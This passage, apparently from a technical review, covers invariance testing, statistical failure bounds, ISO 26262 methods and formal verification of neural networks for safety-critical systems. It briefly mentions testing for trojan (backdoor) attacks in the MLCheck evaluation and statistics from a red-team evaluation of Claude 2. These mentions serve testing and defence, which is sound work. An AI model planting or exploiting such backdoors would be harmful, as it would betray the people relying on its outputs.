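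The standard check in escnn applies 20 random transformations to random noise and allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁷ plus a relative error of 10⁻⁵. For convolutions on images, escnn uses a looser check instead, which allows an absolute error of 0.1 plus a relative error of 10%, because rotation through an arbitrary angle is never exact on a grid of pixels. To reduce interpolation and border effects, this check rotates a photograph at five times the resolution the layer needs and shrinks it afterwards, averages the output in 5 × 5 blocks, and compares only a central disc that covers about a fifth of the area. In a discussion titled *testimage.jpeg missing*, the developer explains that he chose a fixed picture to keep results comparable over time, and a photograph because random noise does not represent natural images.

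The image check seems to contain a mistake that makes it weaker than intended. By default, the resizing function it calls already rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. The code then divides by 255 again and subtracts 0.5, so every value ends up between −0.5 and about −0.496, and the photograph becomes an almost uniform grey. On such an image, Sobel-X with its usual weights (1, 2, 1) would produce outputs below 0.02, so it would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 even though it is not equivariant under quarter-turns. Running the check on a deliberately broken filter would have exposed the mistake.

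A third library, EMLP, tests its building blocks for many symmetry groups, and the full set takes about 15 minutes according to EMLP's *Running the Tests*. All of these tests check the library's code, usually on a single layer with random weights. A developer can still combine correct layers into a network that isn't equivariant, for instance by adding an ordinary layer or choosing the wrong image size. Training can also enlarge small errors, and the escnn documentation warns that optimisation can use them to break the symmetry if the training data don't have it. Developers therefore need to repeat the test on the whole trained network, with seed inputs from the operational design domain.

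### ML4ML and its successors

In *ML4ML*, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) argued that a single score leaves out too much, and trained a second model to judge the results of invariance tests. They rotated each picture by every whole number of degrees from −15 to 15 and compared all 31 versions with each other, not just with the original. For each pair of angles, they took the root mean square of the difference over all pictures. This gave a 31 × 31 table, the *variance matrix*, which they displayed as a coloured image. They made one matrix from the final scores and four from the last two convolutional layers.

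In a well-behaved network, the difference grows smoothly with the gap between the two angles. Some matrices didn't show this. In one, the copies rotated by −15 and 15 degrees each differed more from the original than from each other. Interpolation could explain this, since software resamples both rotated copies but not the original. A test that compares each copy only with the original can't reveal this pattern.

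Liao and colleagues trained 600 small image networks, and three specialists judged from the matrices and other information whether each network was invariant. Twelve of the networks had a *robust accuracy* (the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly at every angle) of about 66.5%, yet the specialists judged five of them invariant and the other seven not. The team then computed 80 numerical features from each network's five matrices and trained an automatic assessor on the specialists' verdicts. For rotation on CIFAR-10, the best type of assessor, a random forest, agreed with the specialists on 91% of the networks, compared with 77% for a simple threshold on robust accuracy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the random forest agreed on 88% and the threshold on 83%.

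These percentages measure agreement with the specialists, not with an independent measure of the networks' invariance. The specialists had looked at the same matrices the assessor analysed, which favours the assessor over a rule that uses only accuracy. The specialists also stated no tolerance for their verdicts, so an engineer can't trace an assessor's "not invariant" to a requirement that the network violated. The matrices are more useful than the verdicts because they show a developer at which angles and in which layer a network behaves oddly.

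*Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) extended the framework to changes of background. Unlike angles, backgrounds have no natural order, so the thesis also develops a measure of similarity between images to arrange the test data. More recent methods still use simpler scores. *TestifAI* rates each test by a share of inputs, and CKA gives one number per layer and transformation without requiring a collection of 600 networks or a panel of specialists.

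## How much a set of passed tests shows

Suppose a tester draws 300 photographs at random from the conditions in which the pedestrian classifier has to work and rotates each by a random angle between −3 and 3 degrees, and the classifier passes all 300 tests. Its true failure rate, over all the images and angles it will meet, could easily be above zero, so the passes support only an upper bound on that rate. For example, a network that fails one test in 1,000 passes 300 in a row about 74% of the time.

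### When no test fails

Call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the network passes each one with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 passes, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. "95% confidence" means that a network with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the 300 tests more than 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this network's failure rate is below 0.99%, because that chance also depends on the usual failure rates of such networks.

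The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound ten times lower therefore requires about ten times as many tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 tests without a failure for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

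Passing every test reveals little about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that fails one test in 1,000 with one that fails half as often. The first passes 520 tests in a row 59% of the time and the second 77% of the time, so passing all 520 barely helps distinguish them.

A network also needs a true failure rate well below the bound to have a good chance of passing. If the bound is 1%, a network with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets it, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true failure rate has to be about 0.07% or lower.

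If two detectors fail independently and each has a failure rate of at most 1%, developers can multiply the rates to get a bound of 1 in 10,000 for both failing together, without running 30,000 tests. But fog can make both fail at once. Without evidence about such common causes, *R-BED* allows only the smaller of the two rates as the bound, which here is still 1%.

### When some tests fail

The calculation is similar after k failures. The bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

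Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound, and most statistical software can compute it.

| Failures | Bound after 300 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

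A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. For three failures in 300 tests, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0.21% to 2.89%. The bootstrap that Hu and colleagues used can't replace this interval when all 300 tests pass, because every resample would also contain only passes.

The tester has to choose a row of the table before the first test. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 473 gives the network a second chance to pass. A network with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A team that wants to check results during the run needs a bound that holds throughout it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs such a bound for a related quantity, the total probability of the kinds of failure that testing has not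 yet revealed.

### Many runs on few seeds

Suppose the tester has only 100 photographs, rotates each by 36 angles, and all 3,600 runs pass. Putting n = 3,600 into the formula gives a bound of 0.08%, which is far too optimistic because copies of one photograph tend to pass or fail together. If the network can't distinguish a pedestrian's dark coat from a dark hedge, it may fail at every angle.

If 2% of all photographs are like that and the rest never fail, the true failure rate is 2%, but a random sample of 100 seeds contains none of the difficult photographs 13% of the time. The tester would then see 3,600 passes and report a bound 24 times lower than the true rate. Only the 100 seeds are independent, so the bound should be 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. The tester can safely claim that fewer than about 3% of photographs fail at any of the 36 angles.

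Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per seed and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With 36 runs per seed and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 4.5, so 3,600 runs give as much information as about 800 independent ones, or 100 if ρ = 1. Kaur recommends against putting the effective size into the exact formula, which assumes a whole number of independent tests, and suggests a statistical model that includes the dependence. If every run passes, however, the data contain no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the tester should count seeds instead of runs.

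The seeds themselves may form clusters, such as frames from the same drive. A thousand frames from five drives give little evidence about a sixth drive on a different kind of road.

### Average and worst case

When some runs fail, the tester can report the share of runs that failed or the share of seeds that failed at least once. Suppose 20 of the 100 seeds each fail at one angle. Then 20 of the 3,600 runs fail, or 0.56%, but 20% of the seeds fail at least once. If a single seed fails at 20 angles instead, the share of failed runs is still 0.56%, but the share of seeds with a failure is only 1%.

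The worst-case figure is stricter, since it can never be lower than the average and, with 36 angles, can be up to 36 times as high. It also matches the rotation requirement, which covers *any* angle from −3 to 3 degrees, although testing 36 angles can still miss a failure between them. The average reflects performance on the road only if the test includes each angle as often as it occurs there. A bent bracket can hold the camera at 2.4 degrees for months, and if the network misses a certain kind of pedestrian at that angle, it will keep missing them during that time even if it detects them at the other 35 angles.

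Kaur describes a published result that mixes the two figures. Anthropic tested its language model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts for which a response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive single responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A report on rotation tests should therefore give the number of seeds, the number of runs, and how many of each failed.

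Testing new photographs improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than testing new angles. If 3,600 independent photographs are each tested at one random angle and none fail, the result supports an upper bound of 0.08% on the average failure rate, but it gives no comparable bound on how often photographs fail at their worst angle.

### Many requirements at once

A developer may report 95% bounds for 20 requirements together. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the requirements. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes it for systems that must pass several acceptance checks before they process documents automatically. With 20 requirements, each gets 0.05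 / 20 = 0.0025, and supporting a bound of 1% takes 597 tests without a failure for each requirement, about twice the 299 needed without the correction.

The correction is unnecessary if the developer accepts the network only when it passes all 20 tests, and then claims only that every failure rate is below its limit. A network that exceeds one of the limits can be accepted only if it passes the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction matters when the developer keeps the requirements whose tests the network passed and drops the others, for example by removing fog from the operational design domain after a failure in fog.

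### Reusing a test set after a fix

Repeated attempts create the same problem. If ten versions of a network each have a true failure rate of 1% and each faces 299 new tests, the chance that at least one version passes all 299 is 40%. Reusing the same 299 tests is even worse if the developers have retrained the network on the failed images.

A team that expects up to five attempts on one test set can allow each attempt a 1% chance of error, and then needs 459 tests without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1%. This is valid only if the developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes an arrangement close to this. A separate team keeps the certification data and runs the tests, and the developers never retrain on the failed examples, but they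 may receive a description of the conditions in which the network failed. This helps them fix the underlying weakness but also gives them information about the test set, so it is safest to use new data for the final test.

A tester can check whether a fix helped by running the old and new versions on the same tests and comparing only the results that changed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), on AI agents that reuse a benchmark while they improve themselves, writes the improvement as (2q − 1) · d. Here d is the share of tests whose result changed, and q is the share of those changes that were for the better. If 40 of 1,000 results change, with 30 new passes and 10 new failures, then d is 0.04, q is 0.75 and the improvement is two percentage points. With exact lower limits for d and q, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being too high, the results support an improvement of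 only about half a percentage point. The tester should also look at the 10 new failures, since the fix may have broken something that used to work.

### When operation differs from the test data

All these bounds apply only to the population from which the tester drew the seeds. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is about 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%. Either test set would give this figure if the tester weighted the results for cats and dogs by their shares of the German population.

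Weighting works only if the failure rate within each group is the same in the test as in operation. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the groups until failures are about equally likely throughout each one, but admits that nobody can do this systematically for a realistic domain. Weighting also can't account for conditions that are missing from the test data. If 2% of driving takes place in untested conditions, the network might fail every time in them, so a 1% bound on the failure rate in tested conditions becomes an overall bound of 0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%. Kaur points out that if nobody knows how much of operation the test data cover, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in operation.

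A test set can also become unrepresentative later. Salay and Czarnecki mention that a city's appearance changes slowly, and that a camera may be mounted on the vehicle at a different angle from the camera that recorded the data. A bound calculated from last year's photographs should be checked against current ones.

### The dispute over error rates

Three failures in 300 tests may satisfy a requirement that allows a 3% failure rate, but many software engineers would not accept that result. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 strictly, as requiring an assessment of every failed test. They contrast software with hardware, where a very low failure rate is acceptable because nobody can eliminate random failures, such as those caused by worn-out components. Software gives the same wrong answer each time it receives the same input, so engineers can eliminate every error on inputs they know about.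 The standard therefore aims for safety through rigorous development, without relying on a measured error rate.

Wiesbrock argues that this approach doesn't work for trained networks. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, no line of code contains the mistake, and engineers can't adjust the weights to remove that one error. Engineers can probably always find further counterexamples, so a single failure doesn't show that the network is defective, and one error in 10,000 cases may be satisfactory. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, draw the same distinction between a "binary" view of safety, which looks for a definite boundary of safe operation, and a "probabilistic" view, which they favour for complex AI systems. They also note that a network's error rate, weighted by how often each input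 occurs, is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand, which safety engineers already use under IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives.

Both arguments have a weak point. Engineers could eliminate every known error by storing the correct answers for the failed test images, without making the network any safer on the road. But a network's errors don't occur at random as hardware failures do. A network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs will miss the same person at the same crossing every morning, however low its overall error rate. Three failures on unrelated, blurred images give the same bound of 2.56% as three failures on wheelchair users, but only the wheelchair failures point to a defect that developers can describe and try to correct.

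A developer should therefore use the rate to decide whether the network meets its limit, but still investigate every failure for a common cause. This is consistent with Salay and Czarnecki's proposals, which base a maximum error rate on the component's safety level, call for fault-tolerant design where training can't achieve that rate, and require an analysis of why each test passed or failed. The developer can't leave the limit unstated and then decide after the tests that three failures are acceptable.

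### Statistical verifiers

Even if no test fails, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent tests, which is often impractical with real flights or drives. Durand and colleagues faced this limit with a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing and was allowed to miss it on at most one approach in 10,000. Their certification set held 3,488 real images from only nine flights. If images from the same flight pass or fail together, then after nine flights without a failure we can conclude only that at most 28% of flights would have one.

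They therefore proposed a *statistical verifier*, a program that estimates the failure probability from a few well-chosen simulations. It describes each landing approach by a few parameters, here the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and by how often each value occurs. A simulator draws the runway for one combination of values, and the network passes or fails. The verifier fits a simpler model to the results and uses it to choose the next combination, concentrating on those near the border between success and failure. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations for which the simpler model predicts failure.

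In their demonstration, they deliberately stopped after 33 iterations, when the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. As one remedy, they suggest using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it works well. An invariance test could use the same method, with the camera's tilt and the pedestrian's distance as parameters and a paired test in place of the runway check.

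This saving assumes that failures form connected regions that the simpler model can outline. The model would miss an isolated failure between the chosen test points, or a failure caused by something that isn't a parameter, such as wet tarmac. The result is also an estimate, without the exact bound's 95% guarantee, and it applies only to simulated images until flight tests confirm it. Durand and colleagues suggest repeating the chosen test points in real flights to do this.

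Bensalem and colleagues want a guarantee of the form P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the permitted error rate and δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. For 300 tests without a failure, ε is about 1% and δ is 5%. They doubt that a network alone can make ε and δ as small as safety requires, so they add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each input during operation. It compares the network's internal features with those from earlier decisions and rejects the new decision if it resembles known mistakes. A monitor that rejected every input would prevent all errors but make the system useless, so the guarantee has to be reported with the share of inputs rejected. They have bounds for parts of this scheme but leave the combined guarantee to future work.

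### Hypothesis tests for symmetry

Some statistical tests check the data for invariance, although their names suggest that they check a network. *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) presents one. It tests the function behind the data, meaning the average label for each input, to warn developers against building in a symmetry that the task doesn't have.

Unlike a network, this function cannot be queried at a rotated input, so the test rotates a data point, finds the nearest real data point and compares the two labels. It needs limits on how fast the function can change and how large the label noise can be. Suppose the function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and noise makes two labels differ by more than 0.2 in at most 5% of pairs. If a rotated point lies 0.1 from its neighbour and their labels differ by 0.8, distance explains at most 0.1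 of the difference, and the remaining 0.7 is more than noise usually produces. If the symmetry holds, the remaining difference should exceed 0.2 in about two of 40 such comparisons. Eight such cases would give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the symmetry holds) of at most 0.0007, which is strong evidence against the symmetry.

A high p-value does not establish the symmetry, as Christie and Aston stress. In one of their simulations, the function lacked the tested symmetry, and the test rejected the symmetry in all 100 trials when given 1,000 data points with little noise. With 20 times as much noise, it did so in only 9. The test also missed an asymmetry in their experiment with handwritten digits. It didn't reject symmetry under quarter-turns for the digit 6, although two quarter-turns make it a 9. The data for that test consisted of 6s and mirrored 6s, so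 they contained no 9 that could have revealed the problem.

The test can't be reversed so that a low p-value supports the symmetry, because a function can depart from symmetry by an amount too small for any finite dataset to detect. Christie and Aston suggest testing instead whether the departure exceeds a stated threshold. Like replacing exact invariance with a requirement that has a tolerance, this allows small departures.

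Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, test the whole distribution of labels for each input, not just the average, and cover both invariance and equivariance. Their tests build on an older method for unlabelled data, which randomly transforms every data point, recalculates a summary of the dataset and repeats this many times. If the original summary is more extreme than nearly all the others, the symmetry is doubtful. If two of 99 repetitions give a summary at least as extreme as the original, the p-value is (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03. The exact versions keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level even for small samples. *A bootstrap approach for testing invariance under parameterized group actions* (2026) covers data that may be symmetric about a line or plane whose position is unknown.

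Chiu and colleagues also applied their method to a digit classifier trained on transformed copies, using the network's outputs in place of the labels. This tests the network, but a high p-value is no more conclusive than it is with labels. A paired test is more direct because it runs the network on the transformed input, and if there are no failures, the result gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

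## Which properties tests can settle and which need formal verification

The pedestrian classifier's requirement covers every angle from −3 to 3 degrees. Passing 300 tests supports a bound of about 1% on the classifier's failure rate, and passing more lowers that bound but never to zero. Tests can establish such a requirement only if the tester can run every case it covers, so the first step in choosing between testing and proof is to count the cases.

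### Counting the cases

An invariance requirement applies to a set of inputs and a set of transformations, and each set may be finite or continuous.

If the sets of inputs and transformations are both finite, testing every case proves whether the property holds. For example, there are 65,536 two-colour images of 4 × 4 pixels, and rotating any of them by 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives an image in the same set. A tester can run a classifier on all 65,536 images and compare each image's output with the outputs for its three rotations, which makes 196,608 comparisons. If every pair agrees, the classifier is invariant under quarter-turns on these images, and the result needs no confidence level. It holds for the exact program and number format that the tester ran.

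Exhaustive testing can settle a property only when there are few enough cases to run. Digital images are in principle a finite set, but the number of possible 1,280 × 720 colour images has about 6.7 million digits, so they cannot all be tested. Angles are a borderline case. Single-precision arithmetic has about 2.2 billion values between −3 and 3, and testing them all on one photograph would take 25 days at 1,000 runs per second.

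When a network is tested on a fixed list of photographs but the rotation angle is continuous, tests leave gaps between the angles. Suppose the permitted range is 60 degrees wide and the network fails on one photograph only between 17.3 and 17.4 degrees. A random angle misses that interval with probability 599/600, so 100 random angles all miss it with probability (599/600)^100, or about 85%. A 95% chance of finding the failure requires about 1,800 random angles. Testing every 0.1 degrees is certain to find it, but could miss a failure interval 0.01 degrees wide, and nobody knows the width in advance. Ruling out failures of any width requires a proof that bounds the network's output over the whole range of angles.

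Bollig's swap requirement has one transformation and infinitely many inputs, namely all pairs of numbers between 1 and 10. The mirror requirement for a steering network is similar. In these cases, the proof has to compare the network's runs on x and g(x) for every x in the set.

A network that predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms should give the same prediction after any rotation of the molecule, whatever the arrangement of atoms. The possible arrangements and rotations both form continuous sets. Proving this invariance for a trained network of realistic size is usually infeasible, so developers build the symmetry into the network's design and use tests to check the code.

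The table applies the same reasoning to these four examples and to four requirements that are not symmetries.

| Requirement | A test can refute it with | Passed tests support | Passed tests cannot show | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns of all two-colour 4 × 4 images | One image and one turn | The whole requirement, once every case has run | – | Running every case |
| Any angle from −3 to 3 degrees, for 500 listed photographs | One photograph and one angle | A bound on the share of angles that fail | That no angle in between fails | A proof over the range of angles |
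| One swap, for all pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 | One pair | A bound on the share of pairs that fail | That no untested pair fails | A proof comparing two runs |
| Any rotation, for all molecules | One molecule and one rotation | A bound on the share of cases that fail, and confidence in the code | That every molecule passes at every rotation | Building in the symmetry |
| Output range: the steering angle stays within 30 degrees | One input | A bound on the share of inputs that fail | That no input leads outside the range | A proof about single runs, or a limiter after the network |
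| Monotonicity: more vibration never lengthens a bearing's predicted life | Two inputs | A bound on the share of pairs that fail | That no pair breaks the rule | A proof comparing two runs |
| Local stability: small pixel changes to a listed picture never change its label | One altered picture | Stability under the kinds of change tried | That no other small change alters the label | A proof over all small changes |
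| Meaning: the network recognises pedestrians | One photograph of a pedestrian it misses | A bound on the share of pedestrians it misses | That it recognises every pedestrian | Nothing, for lack of a formal definition |

The bounds in the table assume that the tester drew the cases at random from the population in question.

### Output ranges, monotonicity and stability

An output range is the simplest of these properties to prove because it concerns one run of the network at a time. It is also easy to enforce. A line of code after the network can limit every steering angle to at most 30 degrees, though the angle may still be wrong for the road.

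Monotonicity means that an output may move in only one direction when an input rises. Testing it, like testing a symmetry, requires comparing two runs, but the second input can be any larger value instead of one fixed g(x). *MLCHECK* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *hyperproperty* for a property that compares runs. In its example, a loan decision is fair with respect to gender if changing only the applicant's gender never changes the decision. This is an invariance with a finite set of transformations, but if income and age are continuous, establishing it requires a proof that compares two runs.

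Random tests are especially misleading for local stability. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01, and every pixel may rise or fall by 0.01. If all the pixels rise together, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.01. Even the largest change in a million random tests would be about 0.05, a twentieth of the worst case. A tester can use the network's weights to search for the most harmful change, which finds many more failures than random testing, but a harmful change may still exist even if the search doesn't find one.

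### Properties without a formal definition

The specification language in Bollig's lecture notes makes it clear why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians. A formula in this language can contain numbers, variables, sums, multiplication by constants, comparisons, the logical words "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", and the statement that a network N turns x into y. The swap requirement fits easily:

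for all x1, x2, y, z: if x1 and x2 lie between 1 and 10, N(x1, x2) = y and N(x2, x1) = z, then −0.05 ≤ y − z ≤ 0.05.

The pedestrian requirement would have to begin "for all x, if x shows a pedestrian", and nobody knows how to write that condition in terms of pixel values. Testers can still check examples, because people can agree on what a photograph shows.

A proof of invariance can extend a check of one photograph to a range of angles. If people confirm that the photograph shows a pedestrian, the network detects her, and a verifier proves that the label stays the same from −3 to 3 degrees, then the network is right throughout that range. If the network got the photograph wrong, the same proof would show that it is wrong throughout the range.

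Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of detecting every obstacle within 10 metres, which includes every pedestrian in that range. Engineers can specify this requirement precisely and implement it in ordinary code with lidar or radar. It is sufficient if the car only has to avoid whatever is in front of it, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose between two obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers look for such a substitute before using machine learning, and use ordinary programming wherever it is acceptable.

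### Which ISO 26262 methods still apply

ISO 26262 calls for both testing and verification of ordinary software. Its definition of verification includes proofs and less formal checks, such as having colleagues read the code. Salay and Czarnecki checked each method in the 2011 edition to see whether it remains usable when the component is a trained model.

| Method | Salay and Czarnecki's assessment |
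|---|---|
| **Unit testing** | |
| Requirements-based test | Applies as far as the partial specification goes |
| Interface test | Applies directly |
| Fault injection test | Applies, but the faults depend on the type of model |
| Resource usage test | Applies directly |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | Does not apply |
| **Unit verification** | |
| Walk-through | Needs a model that people can interpret |
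| Inspection | Needs a model that people can interpret |
| Semi-formal verification | Possible, for instance as an efficient search for inputs with wrong outputs |
| Formal verification | Needs a proof that the trained model satisfies the partial specification |
| Control flow analysis | Specific to code, but possible for the branches of a decision tree, for example |
| Data flow analysis | Specific to code, but possible for the connections of a neural network, for example |
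| Static code analysis | Possible as automatic checking of the model's properties |
| Semantic code analysis | Possible after translation into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse |

In fault injection, a tester deliberately damages the software to see how it behaves. For a neural network, this can mean randomly changing some of the trained weights. A back-to-back comparison checks code against the design model from which engineers produced it, and a trained network has no such design model. However, developers often compress a network to fit a vehicle's computer, and they have good reason to compare the compressed network with the original. Bollig expresses this comparison as a formal property that requires both networks to assign the same class to every input in a stated set.

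The standard also calls for structural coverage, measured by which statements and branches the tests execute and whether they show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome. Salay and Czarnecki find that branch coverage applies directly to decision trees, while neural networks need substitutes such as neuron coverage. They add that tests written to raise coverage must still meet the dataset requirements. Otherwise, a tester could raise coverage with images that the camera will never record.

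To summarise the damage, Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the recommended methods survives under two conditions. ISO 26262 sorts safety requirements into four levels, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, and grades each method at each level. For a level a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

summed over all methods m of one type. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method is applicable and 0 if it isn't. If one highly recommended and two recommended methods exist and only the highly recommended one is unusable, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The published figures are averages over the four levels, which differ very little.

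| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A missing specification makes about half of both the testing and the verification methods unusable. If the specification exists but nobody can interpret the model, nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but three quarters of the verification methods do not. A pedestrian-detection network normally has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but a second obstacle can't make more methods usable, so its scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Each invariance that developers add to a partial specification makes testing methods usable for the behaviour it covers.

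The scores count methods rather than the faults those methods would find, and treat each method as either usable or not. The figure of 0.26 seems low next to the table of methods, where only walk-throughs and inspections strictly need an interpretable model. Part of the difference may come from methods for other stages of development, such as checks on the software architecture. Salay and Czarnecki also argue that people need some understanding of the implementation to interpret formal verification results.

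### Formal verification since 2018

The verification score is more out of date than the testing score, because in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki could cite only early work on formal verification of trained models. That work included a solver by Katz and colleagues for checking properties of neural networks. Such a solver works directly with the weights, so its users don't need to know what an individual neuron represents.

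EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a collaboration with Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023, applied formal methods to a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground. The project checked the model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and linked the methods to objectives in EASA's guidance for certifying machine learning. According to Cofer (2023), the properties checked included monotonicity.

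The trial shows that engineers can fit formal verification into a certification process, at least for a model whose intended behaviour they can write as formulas. A bearing-life estimator is much easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, and EASA still lists the scalability of the tools as an obstacle, especially for models with many inputs. In May 2022, EASA launched another research project, MLEAP, to examine how to guarantee robustness and good performance on new data. It planned to use ForMuLA's results in one of MLEAP's tasks, and is using MLEAP's findings to draft rules for AI. None of this work defines a pedestrian, so the lack of a specification limits perception networks as much as it did in 2018. ISO has revised its standard since the 2011 edition, so developers should check the current list of methods before relying on the assessment.

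### Using a verifier to generate tests

A verifier can be useful even when it can't analyse the network, for example because the network is too large or the supplier keeps its weights secret. MLCheck, a tool by Sharma and colleagues, trains a simpler model to imitate the one under test, looks for violations in the imitation and then checks whether they also occur in the original.

The tester writes the property in two parts. An "assume" statement describes the inputs, and an "assert" statement describes what must be true of the outputs. For fairness, the assumption is that applicants x and y differ in gender and in nothing else, and the assertion is that the model makes the same decision for both. Other invariances fit the same form if the tester can write the relation between x and y as a formula. MLCheck then works in five steps:

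1. It runs the model under test on random inputs and records the predictions.
2. It trains a decision tree or a small neural network on these predictions. The tester chooses which.
3. It translates this stand-in and the property into a logical formula that has a solution only if the stand-in violates the property. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas containing arithmetic, searches for one.
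4. If Z3 finds a solution, MLCheck runs the model under test on the same inputs. If the model also violates the property, the inputs become a test case.
5. If the model does not violate the property, the stand-in was wrong about those inputs. MLCheck adds them to the training data with the model's actual predictions and, after collecting several such corrections, trains the stand-in again.

To obtain more than one test case, MLCheck adds conditions to the formula that exclude the solutions it has already found. It stops when it reaches the number of samples the tester set.

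Sharma and colleagues evaluated MLCheck on 56 models trained from 24 datasets. They tested properties concerning fairness, relationships between categories (anything labelled a dog must also be labelled an animal) and trojan attacks, in which a planted pattern in the input forces a chosen prediction. They compared MLCheck with specialised tools where these existed and with a general property-based tester where they didn't. MLCheck was often better at finding violations, particularly in hard cases where the other tools found none, and took a similar amount of time.

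If MLCheck finds no violation, the property may still be false. Suppose a loan model treats men and women alike except when their income is between 41,000 and 41,100. A thousand random applicants may include nobody in that band, and if so, the decision tree trained on them won't learn the exception. Z3 can then prove that the tree is fair, but the proof doesn't apply to the loan model. MLCheck is therefore a testing method, even though it contains a verifier. Every failure it reports is genuine, because it has run the original model. Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding none in a random sample, because MLCheck's result can't be used to calculate a bound on the failure rate.

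### The cost of a proof

Proving a property of the network itself can take a great deal of computation. For ReLU networks, Bollig shows that deciding whether a violation exists is *NP-complete* when the property consists of linear comparisons. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This problem is in NP because checking a proposed violation only requires running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

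The proof of NP-hardness builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which contains three variables or their negations. One of Bollig's examples has three clauses:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

The inputs use 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes the small network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which returns 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − x in place of x. The sum of the clause outputs is the number of true clauses. For instance, if X2 and X3 are true, the sum is 3, so that choice solves the puzzle.

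The inputs of a neural network can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow false solutions. To exclude them, the construction adds one more output for each input r:

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

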